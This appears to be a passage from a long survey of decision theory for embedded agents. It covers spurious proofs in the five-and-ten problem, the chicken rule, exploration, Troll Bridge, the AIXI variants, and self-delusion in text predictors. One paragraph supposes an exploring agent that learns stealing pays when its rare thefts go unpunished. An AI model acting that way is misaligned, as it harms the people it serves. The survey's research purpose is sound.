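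They also observe that the true universe depends on the agent's prior. If the agent had started with more confidence in a universe where the $10 bill pays $10, it would have taken that bill, and its favourite hypothesis would have been false.

An agent's doubts about its own hardware don't help much. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%. If it thinks only a malfunction could make it take the $10, it will judge taking the $10 by what happens to malfunctioning agents.

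### The chicken rule

Another approach is to keep the agent from proving what it will do. Under the chicken rule, an agent that proves it won't take an action immediately takes it. Suppose that before comparing payoffs, A checks whether it can prove that it won't take the $10, and then does the same for the $5. If PA proved that A won't take the $10, A would take it, and PA would have proved something false. So as long as PA proves only truths, it can't prove that A won't take the $10.

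The rule also blocks the spurious proof at its third line. Suppose again that P is provable. PA can prove from U's code that taking the $10 pays $10, whereas P implies that it pays $0. Both can be true only if A doesn't take the $10, so PA can prove that A doesn't take it. The chicken rule then makes A take it, so P is false. PA can no longer derive □P → P this way, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

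Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents a series of rules that begins with this one. An agent that uses probabilities can perform any act to which it assigns probability 0, or any act whose probability falls below some small number ε. It can also ignore its own probabilities and perform a random act with probability ε, which AI researchers call exploration. All of these rules keep the agent from being too sure of what it will do. The last two also make it try every option now and then, so it can base its estimates on experience.

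### Exploring at random

An agent that explores will sometimes take the $10, find that it gets $10, and learn to take it regularly. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Scott Garrabrant, 2017) considers how well this works with a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones it hasn't had time to prove or refute. It works like a market in which simple programs called traders bet on the statements, and the prices serve as the probabilities. A trader that makes bad bets loses its money and therefore its influence on the prices.

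Garrabrant first shows what can go wrong without exploration. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and uses conditional bets to make the $10 bill look worse than the $5 bill. The agent relies on the market, so it takes the $5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about the $5 are accurate and its bets about the $10 are void when the agent doesn't take it. The trader can then do the same in the next round. Garrabrant calls this obstacle "untaken actions are not observable".

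A reader suggested giving money to other traders, so that the market would always assign every act at least a small probability. Another reader replied that this wouldn't be enough, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10. The same objection applies to action-positive models and the grain of uncertainty, because they make the agent consider an act possible but don't make it perform the act.

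Exploration does make the trader lose money, and Garrabrant's exploring agent learns to take the $10 in all but a small fraction of rounds. The obvious drawback is that an agent that makes many decisions will occasionally do something disastrous on purpose. He thinks a larger problem is that taking an action to explore can have different consequences from choosing it.

His example is a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent takes a $5 or a $10 bill and also gets a reward, potentially much larger, that rises with the probability a predictor gives to its taking the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't foresee when the agent will explore by taking the bill it doesn't usually take. Suppose the agent explores in 1% of rounds and the reward is $100 times the predicted probability. If the agent usually takes the $5, it gets $5 + $99 = $104, but when it explores the $10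 it gets $10 + $99 = $109, so it switches to the $10. It then usually gets $10 + $1 = $11, and exploring the $5 brings only $6, so it doesn't switch back. The agent evaluates its acts by conditioning on them, as EDT requires, but what it has learned from exploration makes it choose as CDT would.

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that sometimes explores and is applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft may not count against the agent, because the interviewer may not be able to predict it or may see no point in punishing it. The agent could then learn that stealing is beneficial. But if it made stealing its normal practice, the interviewer would see this in the code and hire someone else.

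Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee exploration. Suppose the agent knows a bit, 0 or 1, that the predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets an extra $100 provided the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. When the bit is 0, the agent gains nothing by taking the $5. When the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done had the bit been 0. It therefore learns to take the $10 whatever the bit is, and averages $10. If it had committed in advance to taking the $5 whenever the bit was 0, it would have averaged (5 + 110) / 2 = $57.50. Poker players face the same problem, since a player who bets only on good hands reveals what she is holding.

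Updateless decision theory handles this case by having the agent choose the policy that looked best before it learned the bit. A Bayesian agent can do this by going back to its prior. But a logical inductor's early beliefs don't work like a prior it can return to, and Garrabrant did not know how to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction.

### The troll under the bridge

*Troll Bridge* shows that the chicken rule and exploration can cause the kind of proof they were meant to prevent. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. In the example, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying on its own side. A troll under the bridge blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, in which case the agent gets −10.

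In the simplest version, the agent chooses the act for which it can prove the highest payoff, and stays where it is if it can't prove anything useful. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can prove the following:

1. Suppose C is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent wouldn't cross for a payoff of −10, so it must have found a proof that crossing yields 10 or 0.
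3. PA therefore proves that crossing yields −10 and also that it yields something else. Together these imply that the agent doesn't cross, so PA proves that it doesn't.
4. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove this too by following the agent's code. So PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

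The agent proves C, also proves that staying is worth 0, and stays. Demski doesn't object to that decision, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and this agent acts only on proofs and can't prove PA's consistency. He finds it strange that the agent is certain the bridge would explode when it ought to be unsure. The agent treats its own crossing as proof that its logic is unsound.

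C is provable even for a more flexible agent, one that ought to be able to accept a small risk. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove. It follows the chicken rule, crossing if it gives crossing a probability of 0, and otherwise maximises expected value, staying if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose again that C is provable and that the agent crosses. It was certain that crossing would yield −10, which is worse than staying, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. C is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

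This agent refuses to cross however small the danger is, because it considers the explosion inevitable if it crosses. With the original payoffs, an agent that weighed the risk would cross if it thought PA was more likely to be consistent than not. If it lost only a millionth of a unit in the explosion, it would cross unless it was almost certain that PA was inconsistent.

Exploration has the same result if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by exploring. Given a proof of C, the agent wouldn't choose to cross, so if it does cross, it must be exploring or its logic must be inconsistent, and the bridge explodes in both cases. Demski says that an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never chooses to cross again. He leaves out the proof of this claim. A reader questioned whether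 the argument works for agents that can search only finitely many proofs. Demski answered that it does, with some extra assumptions, because of a bounded version of Löb's theorem by Andrew Critch.

Demski calls the puzzle "the real smoking lesion". The hidden state is an inconsistency in the agent's logic instead of a lesion or a parasite. This inconsistency would make the agent cross and would also make the troll blow up the bridge, so the agent avoids crossing, much as the evidential agent avoids petting the kitten. The man with the kitten relied on statistics about infected people, but this agent has no outside evidence that those who cross are inconsistent. It derives the connection between crossing and inconsistency from its own code, and the connection holds because the agent accepts the derivation as a reason not to cross.

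### Is it a mistake to stay?

Several readers thought the agent was right. One restated its reasoning in everyday terms. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it must have proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent agent can do that, so the bridge will explode. Another pointed out that an agent with this code really would cross only if PA were inconsistent. On this view, the agent correctly understands what kind of agent it is, and nobody should blame it for demanding a certainty that logic can't provide.

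Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she plays something else. She treats the move's foolish appearance as evidence that she will play badly afterwards, when she should judge it by its consequences.

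The reader wasn't persuaded, and argued that if a player's skill varies from day to day, a rash move may be a sign that she is having a bad day, which she is sensible to take into account. Demski conceded this, but maintained that the reasoning is crazy if her only reason for thinking the move foolish is that she would play badly after making it. He also conceded that the agent that relies entirely on proofs may be more like the sensible player, since it has an independent reason never to take a risk, but he thinks the agent that uses probabilities has no such reason.

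Another reader argued that anyone who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. But the reader thought the agent itself, while deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause, and crossing doesn't make arithmetic inconsistent. A defender of CDT would say the same about the parasite. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory have told Demski that it makes sense for the agent to think it controls whether PA is consistent, and that the troll is therefore unfair. Demski thinks this is the central disagreement, at least for the version with proofs.

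The agent that uses probabilities does seem to be making a mistake. It has the proof and gets 0, while simpler agents that know less about their situation do better. Demski describes a learning agent that doesn't reason about logic at all. If it starts out optimistic about crossing, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing, although the troll blows up the bridge whenever it crosses by exploring.

The example is somewhat weaker because Demski can change the troll to meet objections. When a reader pointed out that the original proof fails if the agent crosses by default, Demski changed the troll so that it also punishes crossing by default. He defends such changes by saying that the troll should punish whatever supporters of a given decision theory would call bad reasoning. Another reader proposed a troll that punishes anyone who crosses despite a proof that crossing yields −10. No agent with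 sensible expectations about staying could cross that troll's bridge unpunished. Demski answered that calling this bad reasoning assumes that agents should judge acts by what they can prove about them, which he disputes.

### Other ways to evaluate an act

Demski doesn't think agents can simply drop the chicken rule, because spurious proofs would return, and they are much more common than trolls. Agents need a better account of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if the agent did something it might not do.

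Soares and Fallenstein examine two formal approaches, one based on causal graphs and the other on proof search. With a causal graph, the agent evaluates an act by intervention, as in CDT. In the five-and-ten problem, this means replacing A's output in U's code with 10 and seeing that U pays $10. No proof about A's behaviour can interfere, because the calculation no longer involves that behaviour. But the method needs a graph in which a single node represents the agent's action, and source code doesn't contain such a graph. If the world contains a second copy of the agent's program, the agent has to decide whether to replace the output of one copy or both.

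Some proposals keep proof search but rank the consequences of an act by how long it takes to prove them. Eisenstat originally aimed the example at these proposals. According to Demski, they work like generalised chicken rules and have the same trouble with the troll.

A reader of *Troll Bridge* suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it found the harmful proof, or return to an earlier state of belief afterwards. Demski objected that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other conclusions are still unreliable. If the agent instead restores an earlier state exactly, it will find the proof again, and if it leaves itself a warning, it may work out from the warning what it was supposed to forget.

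Demski himself proposes that the agent learn its counterfactuals from experience. Its expectation for an act has to match what happens when it performs the act, but doesn't have to match what it can prove about acts it doesn't perform. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely can then expect to cross this one safely, even if its logic implies that crossing yields −10. A reader worried that an agent that ignores a proof here might ignore good evidence elsewhere. Demski accepts that risk and thinks any solution will carry a similar one, because an agent whose expectations always follow its proofs will always refuse to cross the troll's bridge. But his proposal has the same problems as exploration, because it depends on the agent having performed the act before. An agent that has only ever taken the $5 has no experience with the $10 to learn from.

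More recent work relies less on proofs. In their 2025 theory, Meulemans and colleagues describe their evidential agents as acting as if their actions decide which universe they live in. In the simplest case, where every hypothesis is a deterministic universe, taking an action rules out every universe in which the agent does something else. The agent picks the action that leaves the best universes. An agent that treats the consistency of arithmetic as depending on whether it crosses a bridge reasons in much the same way, so anyone who accepts their description should find that agent less strange than Demski does.

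Löb's theorem also makes it hard for agents to trust their successors. Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that uses the same logic, but will do so only if it can prove that the successor's choices will be good. It would like to reason that if the successor proves a plan is good, then the plan is good. This is □P → P again, which the agent can prove only for plans it has already proved good itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their own properties over time, but the paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory.

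Probabilities help here because an agent can rely on a successor that it considers very likely to choose well. They didn't help the agent at the bridge, because it gave probability 1 to everything it could prove, including that the bridge would explode.

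## A robot that may be malfunctioning

The agent at the troll's bridge proved that it would cross only if its logic was inconsistent. An agent can have a similar belief about its hardware without proving anything. Suppose a robot comes to a fork in the road. Going left is worth 5. Going right is worth 10 if its circuits are sound, but −100 if they have been damaged by a cosmic ray (a particle from space that can flip bits in a computer's memory). The robot thinks damage is very unlikely, but it also thinks that it would go right only if it was damaged.

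### The cosmic ray problem

Under EDT, the robot conditions on going right, concludes that it must be damaged, and assigns going right a value of −100. It therefore goes left at this fork and every later one, so it never learns the value of going right when undamaged.

An early version of the case appears in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). An agent is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it conditions on taking the best action, it concludes that it has been compromised and should pay a large sum for a reset, so the poor action can look better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add dollar amounts in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital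 check-up. Eve, who follows EDT, believes that she almost always takes the $1. If she took the $100, a cosmic ray would almost certainly be the reason and she would lose $900 overall, so she takes the $1.

How bad this gets depends on the agent's self-model. In the robot's case, let d be the probability of damage, say one in a million, and suppose that damage always sends the robot right. Let r be the probability, according to its self-model, that it goes right when it is sound. Then

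P(damaged | right) = d / (d + (1 − d)r)

EDT: V(right) = 10 − 110 · P(damaged | right)

If r is 0, only damaged robots go right, and going right scores −100. If r is ten in a million, one in eleven robots that go right is damaged, and going right scores 0 on average. The two roads have the same average score when r is about 21 in a million. If r is higher, the robot goes right, sees itself doing so and raises r further, until damage is no longer a plausible explanation for going right and the average score for going right is almost 10.

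So a robot that starts with r below 21 in a million always goes left, one that starts above it always goes right, and experience confirms what each believed about itself. Even a real cosmic ray won't correct the first robot, because the robot will then go right and lose 100, as it feared. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a general danger of spurious counterfactuals. An agent that wrongly marks an action as bad avoids it, and so may lose the feedback that would have corrected the mistake.

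Under CDT, the probability of damage stays at one in a million whichever road the robot considers, so it goes right. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine telling a follower of CDT that he takes the $100 only when cosmic rays hit him. He takes the $100 anyway, which makes the warning false. A follower of functional decision theory also takes the $100, because a different output from its decision function would not make a cosmic ray more likely.

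Paul kept changing his mind about pressing the button because the more confident he became that he would press it, the more likely he thought he was to be a psychopath. The robot does not keep changing its mind like this. As it becomes more confident that it will go right, going right becomes weaker evidence of damage, because undamaged robots now go right too.

Better self-knowledge helps less here than it did for the man with the kitten. Suppose the robot runs a self-test that is wrong one time in a thousand, and the test reports that the robot's circuits are sound. If r is ten in a million, this result lowers the odds of damage given a right turn from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 10,000, and the robot goes right. If r is 0, the test changes nothing, because only damaged robots go right, so a robot that passed the test and went right would still be damaged. If r is 0 and the test could never be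 wrong, a right turn would have probability zero, and the robot would be dividing by zero again.

A defender of EDT can blame the self-model, since EDT doesn't require the robot to start with such a low r. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of defence while discussing a blackmail puzzle, using an argument they credit to Joyce. They argue that we can't call EDT the right theory of rational choice if its followers choose well only when someone else has already found the best act and taught them to expect it of themselves. The objection seems fair in the robot's case, because both self-models predict its behaviour accurately and accuracy alone gives the robot no reason to prefer the better one.

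A little random exploration would also let the robot choose to go right. If it went right at random at one fork in a thousand, damage would cause only about one in a thousand of its right turns, and going right would score 9.9. This works only if exploration is much more common than damage and the robot doesn't count exploration as a fault.

### The radioactive room

The robot at the fork concludes too much from an action it is only considering. An agent can also fail by not learning from its past actions. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up the site of a nuclear disaster. Radiation in some of the rooms flips bits in its circuits and makes it misbehave. A robot that worked like AIXI would never learn to stay out of those rooms, because each time it would plan to behave properly.

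Suppose that cleaning a room is worth 10, wrecking its equipment is worth −50 and staying outside is worth 0. The robot always intends to clean, but in a radioactive room it wrecks the equipment half the time, so an average visit is worth −20. After a hundred visits, the robot has learned that cleaning brings 10 and wrecking brings −50. But when it estimates the value of another visit, it assumes that it will choose the best action once it is inside, which is cleaning. It therefore values the visit at 10 and goes in again.

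AIXI's history includes the fifty or so times it wrecked the equipment, but it doesn't treat them as evidence against this plan. Its hypotheses don't predict its own actions, so it never learns how it tends to behave in the room. Wyeth sums this up by applying to AIXI the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction," which comes from the debate about self-prediction.

Wyeth uses the room in place of Soares's Heating Up game. In that game, an agent may take one of ten prizes from a box or do a very long calculation that lets it take all ten. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Soares argued that AIXI couldn't handle this because it has no idea that hardware computes its thoughts. Wyeth doubts that the example works, because a program that approximated AIXI and controlled which calculations ran on its hardware would learn from experience which choices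 led to heat, just as it learned about anything else in its environment. His example avoids this objection because the damage affects the choices themselves.

### Corrupted actions

Wyeth represents such faults by a function f, which takes the action the agent selects and returns the action that actually happens. Its output can also depend on earlier actions and percepts, so f can leave the robot's chosen actions unchanged in the corridor and scramble them in the radioactive room.

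To handle this, he and Hutter devised a variant of AIXI that he calls hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. At every step, it recomputes what it would have chosen at each earlier step and treats those choices as the actions it took. A bad visit to the room then appears in its history as a decision to clean, followed by the sight of wrecked equipment. It learns that decisions to clean have poor results in this room, and its score for going in falls towards −20.

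Hardened AIXI still has no beliefs about its own behaviour. It gets the right answer by treating its faulty circuits as part of the outside world. This is enough for the robot, but the agent cannot use its choices as evidence about anything else, such as what a copy of it is doing.

### Joint AIXI and Self-AIXI

Joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter analyse, does have beliefs about its own behaviour. It replaces AIXI's mixture of environments with one universal distribution over the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so it treats its own actions as data too. Wyeth and Hutter describe it as a kind of sequential action-evidential decision theory, the theory under which the kitten-avoiding agent went to the doctor.

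Joint AIXI would probably still keep entering the room. It uses its past actions as evidence about which hypothesis is true, but like AIXI, it plans as if it will take the best action at each later step. It could become certain that it is in a universe where it wrecks equipment half the time and still evaluate a visit as if it were going to clean.

It also loses AIXI's guarantee of eventually predicting well. If the true environment is deterministic and has a weight of 1/1,000 in AIXI's mixture, the mixture gives the whole sequence of correct percepts a probability of at least 1/1,000, however long the agent runs and whatever it does. The mixture can therefore give the correct percept a probability of one half or less no more than nine times, because ten halvings would bring the total down to 1/1,024.

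Joint AIXI's predictor has no such limit, so it can fail to learn the environment that merely copies its actions. Wyeth and Hutter show that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it gives to all the correct percepts together shrinks to zero. The proof adapts an earlier theorem about predicting every second bit of a sequence when that bit always repeats the one before it. However many repetitions the predictor has seen, there are later points where its probability for the right bit falls short of 1 by some fixed amount.

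In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions. This is a natural worst case because joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so it may have no hypothesis that describes them correctly. But the theorem does not show that joint AIXI itself behaves badly, because it is still an open question whether the agent's own choices could produce a sequence like the adversary's.

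The failure also depends on the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol adding up to less than one, which happens because some programs in the mixture stop printing at some point. If the predictor gives 0.3 to a 0 and 0.6 to a 1, the remaining 0.1 belongs to programs that will print nothing more. Normalisation divides both numbers by 0.9, which gives 1/3 and 2/3. This rescaling restores learning in deterministic environments, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but that question is also open.

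They also mention a compromise in which the hypotheses still describe whole histories, but gain or lose weight only by how well they predict percepts. This mixture has AIXI's guarantee, but its weights no longer depend on how well each hypothesis predicted the agent's actions, so it loses the evidence that joint AIXI was meant to use.

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) gave an agent a self-model for a different reason. AIXI searches through all its possible futures at every step and then discards the work. Practical systems such as MuZero, which learns to play board games, save some of this effort by training a network to predict the moves their search recommends. Catt and colleagues wanted an idealised agent that works this way so they could study its performance in theory.

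Their agent, Self-AIXI, has two separate mixtures. One, written ξ, contains possible environments and learns from percepts. The other, written ζ, contains possible policies and learns from the agent's own actions. Let h be the history so far, hae the history after action a and percept e, x the action after that, and γ a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The two agents score an action as follows:

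AIXI: Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) [u(e) + γ · maxₓ Q(hae, x)]

Self-AIXI: Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) [u(e) + γ · Σₓ ζ(x | hae) Q(hae, x)]

AIXI assumes its next action will be the best one. Self-AIXI optimises only its current action and averages over the later actions its self-model predicts. The action it chooses is at least as good as the average of those the self-model predicted for that step. The choice then becomes new data for the self-model, which learns to predict the improvement.

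In the radioactive room, this makes the difference between a score of 10 and one of −20. Suppose Self-AIXI starts out 99% sure that it misbehaves only once in a thousand visits, and 1% sure that it wrecks equipment half the time in this room. It scores a visit at 9.6 and goes in. The first time it wrecks something there, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis fall from 99:1 to about 1:5. Another visit now scores about −15 (ignoring the discount), so Self-AIXI stays out.

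Catt and colleagues tested a practical approximation of Self-AIXI against one of AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two. They also prove that Self-AIXI performs as well as AIXI in the long run, provided that the mixture ζ includes the agent's own policy. Choosing policies that meet this condition is not simple, because adding a policy to ζ changes the agent's predictions about itself, which may change what it does, so the added policy may no longer be its own. Catt and colleagues leave the choice of policies to later work, and Wyeth objects that they never give an example that meets the condition.

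### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle avoids this circularity. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the idea in 2015. A query to the oracle consists of a program and a number p, and the oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

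The oracle needs random answers to handle Bob, the rebel who defied predictions. Suppose Bob asks the oracle whether he will press the button with probability greater than 0.5, and then does the opposite of what it answers. If the oracle always answers yes, he never presses the button, and if it always answers no, he always presses it, so both answers are wrong. But if it answers yes half the time, he presses the button half the time. The probability is then exactly 0.5, and the oracle's rules allow a random answer in that case.

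With such an oracle, the agent can belong to its own hypothesis class. Its hypotheses are programs that use the oracle, and its policy is too, as long as it chooses at random between actions that score the same. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, an earlier agent built this way. No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but one can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, so running a program for longer and longer can approximate reflective AIXI. They see its unlimited computing power as its main limitation, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself.

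The forum post *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses a related device for the five-and-ten problem, an oracle that answers conditional questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle. The post proves that such an oracle can be accurate about itself, and that an EDT agent using it takes the $10. It isn't obvious that this would help the robot at the fork. As long as only damaged robots go right, an accurate oracle would still answer that robots that go right lose 100.

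### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth combines these ideas in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. Like joint AIXI and the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues, it has a single distribution over actions and percepts. Its hypotheses are programs that use a reflective oracle, so one of them describes the agent correctly and the agent can learn to predict itself. It plans only one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does. Wyeth chose this because it doesn't assume that the agent will control its later actions.

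Once the oracle is available, it matters little whether the agent has one distribution or two. Wyeth shows that each arrangement gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. An agent that starts with separate beliefs about itself and its environment can learn that the two are connected, and one that starts with joint beliefs can learn that they are not.

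The agent needs no special mechanism for handling faults in the radioactive room. If the environment, the policy and the fault function f are all programs that can use the oracle, the agent learns to predict the histories it actually produces, including the faults. If f also gives every action a fixed minimum probability at every step, the agent learns the value of every action, and its choices become nearly optimal. Wyeth admits that this second condition builds in exploration, since the faults make the agent try actions it would not have chosen.

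Cosmic rays at the fork would not provide this benefit. In Wyeth's model, a fault changes which action happens but not what that action leads to, so if a fault sent the robot right, the robot would earn 10 and learn that going right is good. The cosmic ray sends the robot right but also makes the right-hand road worth −100, so the robot's only experience of that road is misleading.

Self-reflective AIXI also responds badly to some faults that hardened AIXI can learn to compensate for. Suppose a robot's wires are crossed, so that it turns left when it selects right, and vice versa. Hardened AIXI can learn to select left when it wants to go right. Self-reflective AIXI scores the turn that actually happens, so when it wants to go right it selects right, and the robot turns left. Wyeth finds this acceptable because he thinks a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants, assuming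 it has control. This may not satisfy an engineer who needs the faulty robot to turn the way it intends.

Wyeth also asks what would happen if the agent read its own source code and became sure of its future decisions. The agent can't divide by zero, because it never gives any finite history a probability of zero. He leaves open what happens when learning drives the probability of some actions very close to zero. The robot at the fork suggests one possibility, since it could go left forever even with a positive r, if r was below 21 in a million.

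### Sink or swim

An agent that can doubt itself can also do so too much. Wyeth gives an example that he credits to a forum user called Diffractor. An agent wants to get from one island to another and is an excellent swimmer. Once in the water, it could swim across or choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

Suppose that reaching the other island is worth 10, drowning is worth −100 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent thinks that it will swim with probability p once it is in the water, then

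V(jump) = 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

and it jumps only if p is above 0.909. At 0.95, jumping scores 4.5, so the agent jumps in, swims across and learns that it can trust itself. At 0.9, jumping scores −1, so it stays where it is and gets no evidence about what it would have done in the water. In fact it would have swum, because at that point swimming would have scored 10 and sinking −100.

The agent can make thousands of good decisions on land without becoming confident enough to jump. Suppose it assigns probability 0.5 to the hypothesis that it always takes the action that scores best, 0.3 to the hypothesis that it chooses at random between its two options, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that it chooses well on land but sinks in water. At first p is 0.65. After twenty good decisions on land, the agent has almost ruled out the second hypothesis, and p has risen to 0.71. Further good decisions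 on land can't raise p above that, because the first and third hypotheses make the same predictions about everything the agent does there. The agent would jump only if it had started out thinking the first hypothesis more than ten times as likely as the third.

A preference for simple hypotheses might produce that ratio. In a universal mixture, each extra bit in a program halves its weight. If the exception about water adds four bits, the third hypothesis starts with a sixteenth of the weight of the first. After enough decisions on land, p is 16/17, or 0.94, and the agent jumps. If the exception adds only three bits, p is 8/9, or 0.89, and the agent stays on the island for good. So whether the agent ever crosses may depend on the programming language it uses for its hypotheses.

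The agents in this section differ mainly in whether they predict their later actions. If they all know that swimming works and have had no accidents in water, they do as follows:

| Agent | How it scores later steps | Radioactive room | Sink or swim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | assumes it will act well | keeps going in | jumps |
| Hardened AIXI | assumes it will choose well, but learns where choices misfire | stays out | jumps, unless it expects misfires in water |
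| Joint AIXI | assumes it will act well | keeps going in | jumps |
| Self-AIXI | predicts what it will do | stays out | jumps if p is above 0.909 |
| Self-reflective AIXI | predicts what it will do | stays out | jumps if p is above 0.909 |

Wyeth points out that AIXI has a similar problem whenever it suspects its environment contains traps it can't escape, since it may then be too cautious to find out. He finds the agent on the island more jarring, because it could have been built to trust itself by planning all its steps in advance. But an agent built that way would go back into the radioactive room, and he suspects the trade-off is unavoidable. Self-doubt can also be right when the agent is deciding whether to swim. If it got a cramp and drowned on one swim in five, jumping would be worth −12, and the agent would be right to stay on the island.

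The example also weakens Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. They assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that when it leaves its usual path, it doesn't fall much further short of the best possible result than it does on that path. They conjecture that this holds except in some exotic cases. If p is 0.5, the agent on the island falls 10 short by staying, but once it is in the water it falls 55 short by its own estimate. Wyeth says the assumption in effect gives the agent the knowledge that it would swim, although it has never jumped.

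He tried to replace it with a more transparent condition, which he calls self-trust. According to his theorem, an agent in a deterministic environment chooses almost optimally if it is sufficiently confident about what its environment is like and sufficiently confident that it will keep choosing by its current method. The agent would not have to assume that its choices are good. He later marked the theorem as broken because the proof relied on the agent's estimates for actions it doesn't take, and those estimates can be too low.

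A version of sink or swim shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its own policy, which is to stay on the island, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is a faulty robot that acts at random. If it conditions on jumping, it rules out the first hypothesis, because an agent with that policy doesn't jump, and concludes that it is the faulty robot. That robot would drown half the time, so jumping scores −45 and the agent stays. The agent is right to trust itself almost completely, but it still misses out on 10 units. Raising its confidence to 99.9999% would make no difference, because only a faulty robot would jump. The robot at the fork went wrong for the same reason.

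Wyeth thinks a specially chosen reflective oracle might allow a repair, but he doubts the theorem is true as he stated it. His post still carried the warning in May 2026. He is also dissatisfied that the agent would come to trust itself by starting with extra weight on the hypothesis that it follows its own policy. He would rather give it that knowledge as a logical statement about itself, but he has not worked out how.

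## A text predictor that takes its own output as evidence

Wyeth and Meulemans and colleagues designed agents to predict their own actions. A language model comes to do this through training, where it learns to predict the next word of texts that people have written. It writes by drawing a word from its prediction, adding that word to the text and predicting the next one. The text then contains both its own words and other people's, and the model processes them all in the same way.

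Taking its own output as evidence can mislead a text predictor when the people who wrote its training texts knew something that it doesn't. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this mistake self-delusion and illustrate it with an imagined fast-food AI. A customer asks what is on the menu, and the AI answers that there are cheeseburgers, although it has no information about the menu. People who say what is on a menu have usually looked at it, so the AI treats its own answer as evidence that there are cheeseburgers. The customer tells it twice that the menu is tacos, and it agrees both times, but it offers cheeseburgers when he asks again.

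### Two boxes and two levers

In the simplest example that Ortega and colleagues give, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Anyone watching the expert can be certain where the prize is as soon as he picks a box. When the model has to pick without being told where the prize is, it opens each box with probability 0.5. It then updates on its own choice as if the expert had made it, and assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, even though the box contains the frog half the time.

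The same mistake can survive contrary evidence. Suppose that one of two levers is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The good lever pays out 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. The expert knows which is which and pulls the good lever with probability 0.9. The model, which doesn't know, happens to pull lever 1 and gets nothing. If it counts its own pull as evidence, it multiplies the prior, the expert's tendency and the chance of getting nothing:

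Lever 1 is good: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09

Lever 2 is good: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04

It therefore still assigns probability 0.09 / 0.13 = 0.69 to lever 1 being good. If it treats the pull as an intervention, do(a), the middle factor drops out, the products become 0.1 and 0.4, and the probability falls to 0.2.

The figure of 0.69 is wrong for the model because no expert chose lever 1. It would be right for someone who had seen the expert pull that lever and get nothing, since the expert seldom pulls the wrong lever and even the good lever sometimes fails.

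Each pull multiplies the odds that the chosen lever is good by 9, and getting nothing divides them by only 4, so the model assigns a lever a higher probability of being good each time that lever pays nothing. After two failures, the probability that lever 1 is good is 0.84, and after three it is 0.92. If the model treated its pulls as interventions, the probability after two failures would be 0.06. Once the model is nearly certain that the bad lever is good, it imitates an expert who believes the same and pulls that lever nine times in ten. Over ten pulls at that rate, its choices multiply the odds that the bad lever is good by 9⁸, or about 43 million, while typical payouts divide them by about 4,000.

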